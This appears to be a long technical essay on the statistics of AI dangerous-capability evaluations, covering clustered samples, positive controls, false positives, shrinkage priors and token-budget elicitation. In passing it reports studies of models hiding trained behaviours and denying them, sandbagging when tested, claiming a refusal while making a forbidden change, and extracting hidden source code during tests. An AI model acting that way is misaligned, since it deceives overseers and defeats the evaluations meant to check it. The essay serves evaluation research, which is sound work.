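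With clusters of 10 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as 274 independent ones. With clusters of 25, the design effect is 3.4, and the 520 prompts count as 153. For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the clean run then cuts the odds of danger only about twofold, compared with 14-fold if all 520 prompts were independent. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in these formulas is a rough approximation, and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly.

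Real benchmarks can be much worse than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, contains about 45 questions built from each of its rules, and the correlation between questions from the same rule is about 0.9. This gives a design effect of about 40, so the benchmark provides as much information as roughly 130 independent questions.

The red team in the running example drew its 20 tasks at random from the full set, so they count as 20 independent tasks when estimating the solve rate on that set. If it had instead picked five simulated networks and tried four attacks on each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same network, the 20 attacks would count as only eight independent tasks. Eight independent failures would give an upper bound of 31%, well above the forecast.

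Repeating the same task helps when the model's behaviour varies from run to run. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on simulated office systems and checked the database for damage after each run. In the models held back for confirmation, no task led to damage on every run. Among 13 pairs of model and task where damage did occur, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on one task in 5 of 32 runs. For a model with that damage rate compared with one that never causes damage, one clean run on the task has a likelihood ratio of 0.84, and 16 clean runs have a ratio of about 0.07. Those 16 runs would be good evidence about that task but would provide very little evidence about other tasks.

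For long tasks, the meaning of a null result also depends on what an attacker loses by failing. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 evaluation that had split a task into four milestones and started two Gemini models ten times at each. Both models failed every time, but that result is still consistent with a success rate of about 9% at each milestone.

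If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which at a 9% chance each happens about once in 17,000 tries. Based on the test record, the chance of completing the task then stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts at a milestone. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that limit for only 10 attempts. An intruder who keeps a foothold in a network after a failed step is closer to the second case. Both figures also assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, an assumption the tests did not check.

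### Measuring q1 with a positive control

Evaluators can count the trials, but to estimate q1 they need a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. They can run the same test on that model and measure how often the test succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but hardly ever publish how often their tests succeed on them. Without that figure, nobody can judge how strongly a null result suggests that a model lacks the capability.

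The red team's control could be an older model that other people, after months of work, got to solve 20% of the attack tasks. If it solves only 5% with the red team's prompts and tools, q1 is closer to 5%, and the 20 failures roughly halve the odds of danger instead of cutting them 31-fold.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show in *AuditBench* how much the choice of control matters. They trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at what the behaviour was. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had lighter training against confessing.

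The experiment did not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report the behaviour in models without it. If that rate is 5%, an audit that finds nothing cuts the odds that a model has the behaviour by a factor of 1.5, 2.3 or 7, depending on which of these success rates the evaluator adopts. A developer that measures its audit on easy controls can honestly report the factor of 7, but that factor may be far too large for a model that is harder to audit.

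A good control should therefore resemble the model under test. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model trained to have a given trait (a "model organism") should show the trait reliably, stay as capable as the original model and produce natural-looking output. All four earlier projects it reviews measured how reliably the trait appeared, but none fully measured how natural the output looked. A control that behaves oddly is easier to catch than a real problem would be, so the estimate of q1 comes out too high.

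How much a failed test proves also depends on the task. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers hid abilities in models and tried to recover them. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the most resistant model. A red team that used only prompts on that task would have had a q1 close to zero, so even repeated failures would have been almost no evidence that the model lacked the ability.

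Even a good control gives too high an estimate of q1 if the new model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Evaluators also need to estimate q0. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that a team looking for models that hid their ability wrongly flagged all three that hid nothing and missed one that was hiding its ability.

### Why one success can prove more than many failures

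One genuine success proves that a model can do something, but a failure rules out only the attempt that failed. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) reanalysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. Safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to release, often depend on such findings. Barnett and Thiergart list, among the main premises of safety cases, that a model which does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it.

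A single success in 520 attempts can be reassuring about how often a model gives bad answers, but it can also be alarming because it shows what the model can do. If the attempts were requests from ordinary users, one bad answer may be fewer than expected. If they were attempts to write a working exploit, the model can write one, and an attacker who also tries 520 times has about a 63% chance of getting it at the same success rate.

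Kaur goes further and gives a null result a likelihood ratio of about 1 on capability, however many trials there are. That is too strong as a general rule, though it holds where the test would almost never detect a capable model. But a null result is evidence of inability when a positive control shows that the procedure catches nine capable models in ten, as Kaur's own 3.17-bit campaign illustrates.

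The false-positive rate ε, the chance that the procedure reports a success from a model without the ability, limits how much a success can prove. The likelihood ratio of a success is q1 / q0, and since q1 cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / ε. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a success raises the odds at most 100-fold, so a prior probability of one in a thousand rises to at most about 9%.

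A test that has produced no known false positives may still have a false-positive rate above zero. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The test had screened 13,000 babies without a positive. If its false-positive rate were zero, Casey certainly had the disorder. If the rate were one in 13,000, the chance was 4.9%, and if it were three in 13,000, the limit given by the rule of three, the chance was 1.7%. Using a prior for the false-positive rate based on what the test's developers knew, Smith, Winkler and Fryback put the chance at 5.3%. Casey, the daughter of one of them, turned out to be healthy.

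Assuming the upper limit for the false-positive rate gives the lowest chance of disease, so it is less cautious than it looks. An evaluator who assumes the worst about a test's false positives will likewise be too quick to dismiss a dangerous result.

AI tests produce false positives for several reasons. The answers may have leaked into the training data, so the model reproduces a solution it could not have worked out. Some biology benchmarks can be solved using simple statistics such as the length of a genetic sequence, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), so a high score need not reflect biological skill. Models also cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code during METR's tests.

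Graders sometimes miss dangerous behavior and sometimes report it when it didn't happen. In Khurdi's experiments, one family of models made a forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal, because the change was visible only in the database. Asking an AI grader to rate the same item several times helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its errors.

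Reproducing a success has the same weakness. A second run helps rule out a lucky guess, but a model that has memorized a leaked answer will pass again. Better checks are to change the task so that the remembered answer is wrong and to read the full record of what the model did. Evaluators can also run the test on models known to lack the ability. If 50 such runs produce no false positives, the false-positive rate ε could still be as high as 5.8%. Even if a capable model would always pass, evaluators could then be sure only that a success on the new model raises the odds by about 17-fold.

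## Shrinkage: weighing the forecast against the sample

The red team has two estimates of the share of attack tasks its model can solve. The forecasters predicted 20%, and based on their past errors, that forecast gets as much weight as about 10 test results. The team measured 0% on 20 tasks. Shrinkage combines the two estimates by moving the measured rate toward the forecast, and it moves the rate further when the sample is small.

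To keep the arithmetic simple, the estimates below assume that the red team's prompts and tools bring out everything the model can do. Real tests bring out less, so the estimates for the red team's model are, if anything, too low.

### The Beta-binomial update

A Beta(a, b) prior gives each possible solve rate p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). If the model solves k of n tasks, the likelihood of that result is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which adds the exponents and produces another Beta distribution:

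Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

So the evaluator adds the successes to a and the failures to b. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, calls a and b "pseudo-counts" and notes that statisticians often read their sum, the prior strength m, as the prior's effective sample size. The new mean is a weighted average:

posterior mean = n/(n+m) × measured rate + m/(n+m) × prior mean

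In the running example, 20 failures turn Beta(2,8) into Beta(2,28). The test results get a weight of 20/30, or two thirds, and the estimated solve rate falls from 20% to 6.7%. The probability that the rate exceeds 10%, the level that would concern the developer, falls from 77% to about 20%.

The failures have greatly lowered the chance of a dangerous solve rate, but it is still one in five. It would take 37 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

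The same counting method works for graded results. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces the Beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one count for each grade instead of one for success and one for failure. A red team could then credit a model for getting halfway through an attack.

### How much the prior strength decides

The forecast and the 20 failures can lead to very different conclusions, depending on how good the forecasters' record is:

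| Typical past error | Prior strength (m) | Weight on the test results | Estimated solve rate | Probability that it is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 | 87% | 2.6% | 4% |
| 0.12 | 10 | 67% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 0.06 | 43 | 32% | 13.7% | 80% |
| 0.04 | 100 | 17% | 16.7% | 99% |

With m = 100, the estimate barely moves and the model is almost certainly above the level of concern. But these forecasters have no grounds for giving their forecast that much weight, because doing so requires a typical error of four percentage points and their smallest miss was five.

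Evaluators can also check a prior by calculating how probable the observed result was under it. Beta(2,8) gave 20 failures out of 20 a probability of 9%, which is unremarkable. Beta(20,80), the version with m = 100, gave it 1.7%. An evaluator who had chosen that prior should suspect that the forecast was less precise than claimed or that the test was poor.

The vaguest forecast gave the lowest probability of danger both before and after the test. With m = 3, it carries very little weight against the 20 failures.

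Shrinkage accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. Over many repeated tests, the shrunken estimate has a smaller average squared error than the measured rate whenever

(μ − p)² < p(1−p) × (2/m + 1/n)

where μ is the forecast and p is the true rate. For a forecast of 20% and a sample of 20, a prior strength of 10 improves on the raw measurement if the true rate is anywhere between about 7% and 45%. The forecast can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and still help. With a strength of 100, the range narrows to between 12% and 32%, so a forecaster who claims that much precision has to be nearly right.

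### Pooling tasks, models and runs

An evaluator can also shrink toward the average of similar results, with or without a forecast. The classic demonstration comes from baseball. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used a formula based on a 1961 result by James and Stein to predict players' batting averages. The data covered 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. The formula pulls each raw average toward the group's:

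shrunken average = group average + c × (raw average − group average)

c = 1 − (k−3)σ²/S

Here k is the number of players, σ² is the variance that luck alone would produce in one player's average, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the raw averages and the group average. If the players differ by little more than luck would explain, c is close to zero and every player's estimate is close to the group average. As the differences grow beyond that, c approaches one and the estimates move closer to the raw averages.

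With at least four quantities to estimate, this kind of shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are, but it may not improve every individual estimate. This matters for safety because an evaluator usually cares more about the error in estimating the model's most dangerous ability than about the total error across all its abilities.

Partial pooling applies the idea to groups of different sizes. Suppose another model attempts 75 tasks in four families and solves 15 of them, or 20%. Suppose also that the spread between the families justifies a prior strength of 10. Each family then starts from Beta(2,8):

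| Task family | Solved | Raw rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web attacks | 10 of 40 | 25% | 24% |
| Reverse engineering | 2 of 20 | 10% | 13% |
| Code-breaking | 0 of 10 | 0% | 10% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 3 of 5 | 60% | 33% |

Shrinkage hardly changes the web result, which is based on 40 attempts, but it nearly halves the result for administrator rights, which is based on five. It also raises the code-breaking estimate above zero, because the model solved none of those tasks but its record elsewhere makes a true success rate of zero unlikely.

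In practice, evaluators have to estimate the strength of the prior from the data along with everything else, and a hierarchical model does this. AISI built a software package for the purpose. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation data as levels: repeated runs of a task, tasks within a subject, subjects within a wider domain, and several models attempting all of them. The package estimates every level at once, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark slightly lowers the estimate for another. AISI designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

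When data are plentiful, pooling has little effect on individual scores. Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each, and the pooled estimates were close to the raw averages. Pooling can change the overall score more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put the overall score midway between the two domain scores.

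Agent tasks need one further adjustment, for variation in success rates between tasks. Luettgau and colleagues ran each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, ten times per model. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, fitted these results better than one that does not. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same excess variation on a mathematics contest and on another agent benchmark.

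Results from earlier models can supply information too. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions and recorded how often each model got each question right. It then used these records to estimate a new model's place in the ranking. The method put at least 65% probability on the most likely position with only 20 questions, but less than 50% with ten or fewer.

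An advantage of this method is that it accounts for which tasks a model solves. Solving a task that no earlier model could solve is stronger evidence of capability than solving an easy one. For the red team, 20 failures on tasks that last year's models sometimes solved would be more surprising, and more informative, than 20 failures on tasks that no model has yet solved.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, a method that resamples whole groups of results. The paper was also meant to promote hierarchical models, which are still rare in AI evaluation. A method that always returned the group average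 would be perfectly stable, so stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

### When pooling misleads

Pooling assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning nobody has a reason beforehand to expect one of them to score higher than another. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. If a cancer drug targets a particular molecule, doctors should expect it to work better in patients whose tumours carry that molecule. Averaging their results with those of other patients would hide the benefit.

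Task families can differ in kind in the same way. If the developer had trained its model heavily on gaining administrator rights, the 60% in the table might be close to the truth and the shrunken 33% far too low. The baseball data include a similar case, Roberto Clemente. Swarthmore College, which publishes the figures, notes that the sample was chosen to include him as a presumed outlier. He hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats, which the formula cut to about .290. He then hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate was about as far off as the raw one.

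More data on the unusual family would solve the problem. If the model had gained administrator rights in 30 of 50 attempts, the same prior would give an estimate of 53%. When collecting more data is too expensive, the FDA's guidance suggests including the known difference in the statistical model and pooling only what remains. For example, an evaluator could estimate one average for families that the developer trained on and another for the rest.

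The software's settings can also cause too much pooling. In their first worked example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which the typical spread between domains is around 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Near a solve rate of 20%, that is 1.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a prior strength of more than 600. They had thousands of answers, easily enough data to outweigh this prior. A red team that copied the setting for families with ten attempts each would get nearly the same estimate for every family, however different the results were.

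The same method can moderate the score of a checkpoint that a developer picked because it looked safe, or combine results from the separate stages of a laboratory trial. In both cases, someone has to judge whether the items are similar enough to pool.

### When the results contradict the forecast

A forecast can also be too reassuring. Suppose an evaluator expects a solve rate of 1% with a prior strength of 100, which gives Beta(1,99). The model then solves 3 of 10 tasks. The ordinary update gives Beta(4,106), with a mean of 3.6%. Under the original prior, three or more successes should occur in about one in 1,750 such tests. The forecast was almost certainly wrong, but the updated estimate is still close to it.

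Statisticians call this prior-data conflict, and those who work on clinical trials have the most practice in handling it. They often want to use data from an older trial to strengthen a new one, without knowing whether the two groups of patients are comparable. In its guidance, the FDA warns that data from adults, given full weight, would often overwhelm a trial in children regardless of what that trial found. Results from last year's models could likewise overwhelm tests of a new model.

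One remedy is a robust mixture prior. The evaluator keeps a 90% weight on Beta(1,99) and puts 10% on a flat prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every solve rate as equally likely. Bayes' rule then updates both the weights and the distributions. The probability of exactly three successes in ten was 0.053% under Beta(1,99) and 9.1% under the flat prior. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 0.00048 and 0.0091, so the flat prior's weight rises from 10% to 95%. The estimated solve rate is 33% under the flat prior alone and about 32% under the mixture.

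The mixture's estimate rises sharply only with a second success. It is about 1% with no successes in ten attempts, 3.4% with one, and 16% with two. The starting weight matters, but even if the flat part began with 1% instead of 10%, three successes would bring the estimate to 22%.

*Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* interprets the weight on the flat part as the probability that the old and new data conflict. For an AI evaluator, that is roughly how often past forecasts have failed badly. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* reports that trial statisticians often choose the weight instead to limit how often the analysis declares a useless drug effective. An evaluator who copied a weight from a drug trial would therefore be using a standard designed for a different kind of mistake.

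Power priors are simpler because they discount all the earlier evidence by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.1, the forecast's 100 results count as 10, and a new sample with 3 successes in 10 gives an estimate of 15.5%. The weakness of power priors, according to the FDA's guidance, is that the discount stays the same whether or not the old and new data agree. A mixture keeps a forecast that agrees with the new data at nearly full weight and drops one that doesn't, but the evaluator has to justify more settings.

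The same mechanism also works in the reassuring direction. The forecasters' earlier mixture allowed a 25% chance that a new training method had made the model's ability jump, and after 20 failures that chance falls to 0.4%. This would be very good news if the test were perfect, but a model with a new kind of ability may also need a new kind of prompting. The red team should not rely on the 0.4% figure until it knows how well its test works.

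### Stating only what the evaluator can defend

Every calculation so far has assumed a complete prior distribution. Reliability engineers have a stricter method, conservative Bayesian inference, for systems that have had few or no accidents. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They object that a mathematically convenient prior adds assumptions nobody can justify, and that these can largely determine the result when there are so few accidents.

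Their assessor instead states a single belief, for example 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer after the test.

Suppose the red team's evaluators will defend only one feature of Beta(2,8), the 7% chance it gives to a solve rate of 5% or less. The worst prior consistent with this puts that 7% exactly at 5% and the other 93% just above 10%. After 20 failures, the probability that the rate exceeds 10% is then

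(0.93 × 0.9^20) / (0.93 × 0.9^20 + 0.07 × 0.95^20) = 82%

The full Beta prior gave 20%. Nobody believes that the solve rate is almost certainly just above 10%, so 82% is a poor best estimate. But the gap between the two figures shows how much the reassuring 20% depended on the smooth shape of the Beta curve. The method is more useful when evaluators have solid independent grounds for confidence. If they could defend a 50% chance that the rate is at most 5%, the worst case after 20 failures would be 25%.

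Zhao and colleagues also warn that naive attempts to be conservative can turn out over-optimistic. The vague forecast with m = 3, for example, looked modest but led to the lowest probability of danger.

### Priors from language models

Evaluators without a forecasting record might ask a language model for a prior. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) audited this practice in November. Zou and Liu asked models to guess how strongly each factor in a dataset affects the outcome, such as how a house's features affect its price. They then tested whether the guesses improved predictions from small samples.

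With samples of 20, the models' guesses clearly improved predictions on six of 18 outside datasets and made them more than 5% worse on four. The models' 95% intervals were unreliable, containing anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true values. An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, because errors in repeated answers had correlations of at least 0.92.

Zou and Liu also compared two ways of deciding how far to trust such a prior. A hard gate accepts the prior in full if it is close enough to the data and otherwise discards it. A mixture weights the prior by how well it explains the data. At worst, the gate's error was 13.9% higher than the best choice's in hindsight, while the mixture's was 7.5% higher.

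The gate did badly because it sometimes gave full weight to a harmful prior. On one air-quality dataset it used the language model's guesses on every trial, although they made predictions 17.5% worse than the best standard method. Most of these experiments used one small, cheap model on ordinary tables of data, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over to attack tasks, but the reason for preferring the mixture does. A team leader who declares that "the forecast stands" or that "the tests have refuted it" is applying a hard gate to a noisy comparison, and a wrong choice puts the full error into the estimate.

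### Can shrinkage hide a real alarm?

A developer usually wants a low estimate, and the prior is the easiest number to adjust. With a forecast as reassuring as a Beta(1,99) prior, a developer whose model succeeds at three attacks in ten can apply the correct formula and report a solve rate of 3.6%, with only a 0.4% probability that the rate exceeds 10%. A reader could not tell from those figures that three of the ten attacks succeeded.

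The problem is the prior's thin tail, which gives very little probability to values far from the mean. Before the test, Beta(1,99) put the chance of a solve rate above 10% at about one in 34,000. No forecaster with only a handful of past predictions can justify odds like that. The mixture with a 10% flat component has a heavier tail, and it puts the same chance at 9% before the test and 93% after the three successes.

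Shrinkage is also less likely to hide an alarming result when evaluators consider the probability of exceeding a threshold as well as the mean. In the table of task families, pooling cut the estimated rate for administrator rights from 60% to 33%, but the probability that the true rate exceeds 10% is still 99%. Luettgau and colleagues similarly argue that decisions should rest on probabilities, because with a threshold of 25% it would be odd to call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky.

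A developer should publish the raw count, the prior and the shrunken estimate together. In its guidance, the FDA asks drug companies to fix and justify the prior in advance, and says that a second analysis with a weak prior often helps to show how much the conclusion depends on the prior. An outsider who disagrees with the forecast can then quickly redo the calculation. Publishing the raw count also keeps any genuine success visible, and a genuine success proves that the model has the capability.

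It is better to estimate the probability as accurately as possible and then account for the harm of a wrong decision when choosing what to do. If evaluators instead raise the estimate to guard against false reassurance, the forecaster, the red team and the manager may each add a margin for safety, until nobody knows what the final probability means. The FDA's guidance describes one way to account for harm in the decision, in which the criteria for approving a drug minimise the expected loss from both kinds of error. A 20% chance that the red team's model is above the level of concern may be far too high for a release without stronger safeguards, even though the model is probably below that level.

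These safeguards still depend on who sets the prior. A developer that gave the flat part a weight of 0.01% could call its prior a robust mixture and report an estimate of about 4% after three successes in ten. Someone outside the company should therefore review the weights before the red team starts.

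## Why first attempts understate capability, and how to correct for it

After 20 failures, the evaluators put the chance of a dangerous solve rate at 20%. That figure depends on the tests having drawn out the model's full ability, which first attempts seldom do. The evaluators may have stopped the model too early or given it a broken tool. A better set-up raised low first scores in Google's Project Naptime and in METR's tests of OpenAI's o1-preview. A model may also underperform deliberately when it detects a test, and the corrections below do not address this.

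Faults like these nearly always lower the measured rate, so they do not average out over many runs as random variation does. Evaluators have to account for them in the calculation.

### When the set-up could not have shown a success

The simplest correction is to allow for the chance that the set-up would have made any model fail, for example because the test environment blocks a network connection that every attack needs. Suppose the evaluators put this chance at 30% before the test, and their prior for the solve rate itself is still Beta(2,8).

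If the set-up works, the probability of 20 failures in a row, averaged over all the solve rates in the prior, is

(8 × 9) / (28 × 29) = 0.0887

If the set-up is faulty, 20 failures are certain. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it was faulty, now that the failures have happened:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.0887) = 0.829

The chance of a fault has risen from 30% to about 83%, because a faulty set-up was 11 times as likely as a working one to produce this result.

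With a faulty set-up, the failures reveal nothing about the model, and the probability that its solve rate exceeds 10% stays at 77.5%. With a working set-up, that probability falls to 19.9%. The evaluators weight the two cases by their new probabilities:

0.829 × 77.5% + 0.171 × 19.9% = 68%

So the test lowers the probability of danger from 77% to 68%, rather than to 20%. The estimated solve rate is about 18%, compared with 6.7% when the evaluators did not question the set-up.

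The 30% is a judgement, but much smaller chances of a fault also matter. If the evaluators initially put the chance of a fault at 10%, the probability of danger after the test is 52%. At 5% it is 41%, and even at 1% it is 26%.

The team has to test separately whether the set-up is faulty, because repeating the same test cannot settle it. If the team initially puts the chance of a fault at 30%, the probability of danger falls to its lowest point, about 66%, after 11 failures. It then rises to 74% after 50 failures and 77% after 200, because a longer run of failures is stronger evidence of a fault.

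### Restoring the evidence with a positive control

The red team can test its set-up with a positive control, by running the same prompts and tools on the older model that other people eventually got to solve 20% of these tasks. If the set-up works, that model should solve at least one of 14 tasks about 96% of the time. One genuine success shows that the set-up can register a success, which rules out the kind of fault considered in the calculation. The 20 failures then count in full, and the probability of danger drops from 68% to 20%.

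If the control fails all 14 tasks, the chance of a fault rises from 83% to 99%. The evaluators should then return to their prior of 77% and repair the set-up before testing the new model again. They can save runs by choosing tasks that the control has solved reliably before. If it normally succeeds on them four times in five, at least one of two runs will succeed 96% of the time.

A set-up that works for the control may still fail for the new model, which might refuse more often or need its tools in a different format. If the evaluators put the chance of this at 5%, the probability of danger is 41%, twice what it would be with a perfect set-up. A quick further check is to give the new model a few easy, harmless tasks in the same environment. If it solves them, at least the tools and the scoring work for it.

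Many set-ups fall between working and broken, and bring out only part of what a model can do. The table shows the probability of danger after 20 failures if the set-up reduces every solve rate to a fixed share of its full value:

| Share of the full solve rate that the test brings out | Probability that the full rate is above 10% |
|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| Half | 44% |
| A quarter | 61% |
| None | 77% |

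Measuring this share takes far more runs than detecting a total fault. Suppose the control, whose full solve rate is 20%, solves 10 of 100 tasks in the red team's set-up. The best estimate of the share is a half, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. With 2 successes in 20 runs, the interval rules out almost no values of the share.

### How results grow with the token budget

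Evaluators often cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. If the cap is too low, the model fails tasks it would have solved with more tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, raised the limits on their private hacking tests, AISI to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular to 1,000 turns. A turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. AISI also used a tool that condensed the record of earlier work so that a model could continue past the length of text it can hold at once. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

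Success grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

S(T) = S(T₀) + c × log₂(T / T₀)

Here S(T) is the success rate with a budget of T tokens, T₀ is a smaller budget the evaluators have already tested, and c is the gain in success rate per doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so c is about 5.4 percentage points.

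On this line, the model would reach a 10% success rate, the developer's level of concern, at just under 4 million tokens. At 1 million tokens it would score about zero, so a red team limited to that budget could easily record 0 successes out of 20. The line can hold only over a middle range, since a success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%.

Cost is a weak reason to set a low cap on tasks like these. AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the red team could give its model 20 full attempts for roughly $200. AISI's samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, so evaluators need to repeat many tasks several times, which raises the total cost.

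Irregular proposes choosing the token budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At a very low budget, this cost is high because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a sensible guide to what an attacker with limited money would do. It is less useful for finding the limit of a model's ability, because a well-funded attacker would pay more than the minimum for an attack that mattered.

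AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time the task takes a skilled person. Token use rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person 20 hours needs 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that evaluators worry about most. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

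The cap also affects forecasts. When AISI raised the cap for its hacking trend from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year became about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. A forecast based on the lower cap may be accurate for tests with that cap and still be much too low for an attacker who uses more tokens. Before combining a forecast with test results, evaluators should check that both are based on the same token cap.

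Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. This weakens the usual positive control, an older model. The older model may reach its best score at a token budget that stops the new model partway through its work. Evaluators would then conclude that their set-up elicits nearly all of the new model's capability, when it does so only for the older one.

### Where larger budgets help less

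The gains vary greatly between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report AISI's results on seven benchmarks, including the two hacking suites. On the other five, they gave six models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. They compared the results with what the same runs had achieved by the usual stopping point:

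| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
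| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence against scaling, because their usual budgets were already large. The TerminalBench gain came from increasing the budget less than 1.5-fold, and the SWE-Bench Pro gain from less than doubling it. AISI reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% over the wider range from 1 to 10 million tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. HealthBench shows a much clearer plateau, since a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing.

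AISI itself warned, based on METR's results, that scaling may not hold for all software tasks. McFadyen and colleagues cite METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) among the studies that found weak or no scaling. But on MirrorCode, Epoch AI's benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and got further than any earlier one. Software is probably too broad a category, since extra tokens seem to help when the task is long and the model can check its own work, for example by running the code.

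Hacking tasks usually meet both conditions, but defensive security work may not. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose with the spending limit. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, larger budgets did not meaningfully improve scores, and the top-scoring model cost less to run than some of the others.

Growth can also slow at very large token budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but past a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance less than the one before, and starting fresh attempts became a better use of tokens than continuing an old one. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance plateaus beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it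 examined.

Even so, evaluators should be slow to announce a plateau. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls METR's early work on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. The models seemed so clumsy that everyone expected scores to level off soon as samples were added, and there was perhaps a slight levelling between 12 and 20 samples. With more data, the scores kept rising. A practical test is to double the budget once more. If the models then solve any new task, the previous score was only a lower bound.

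How a model is allowed to use its tokens also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, and by 9.3 points without that feedback. An attacker usually finds out at once whether an attack on a computer system has worked, so a test that withholds this information will tend to underestimate the model.

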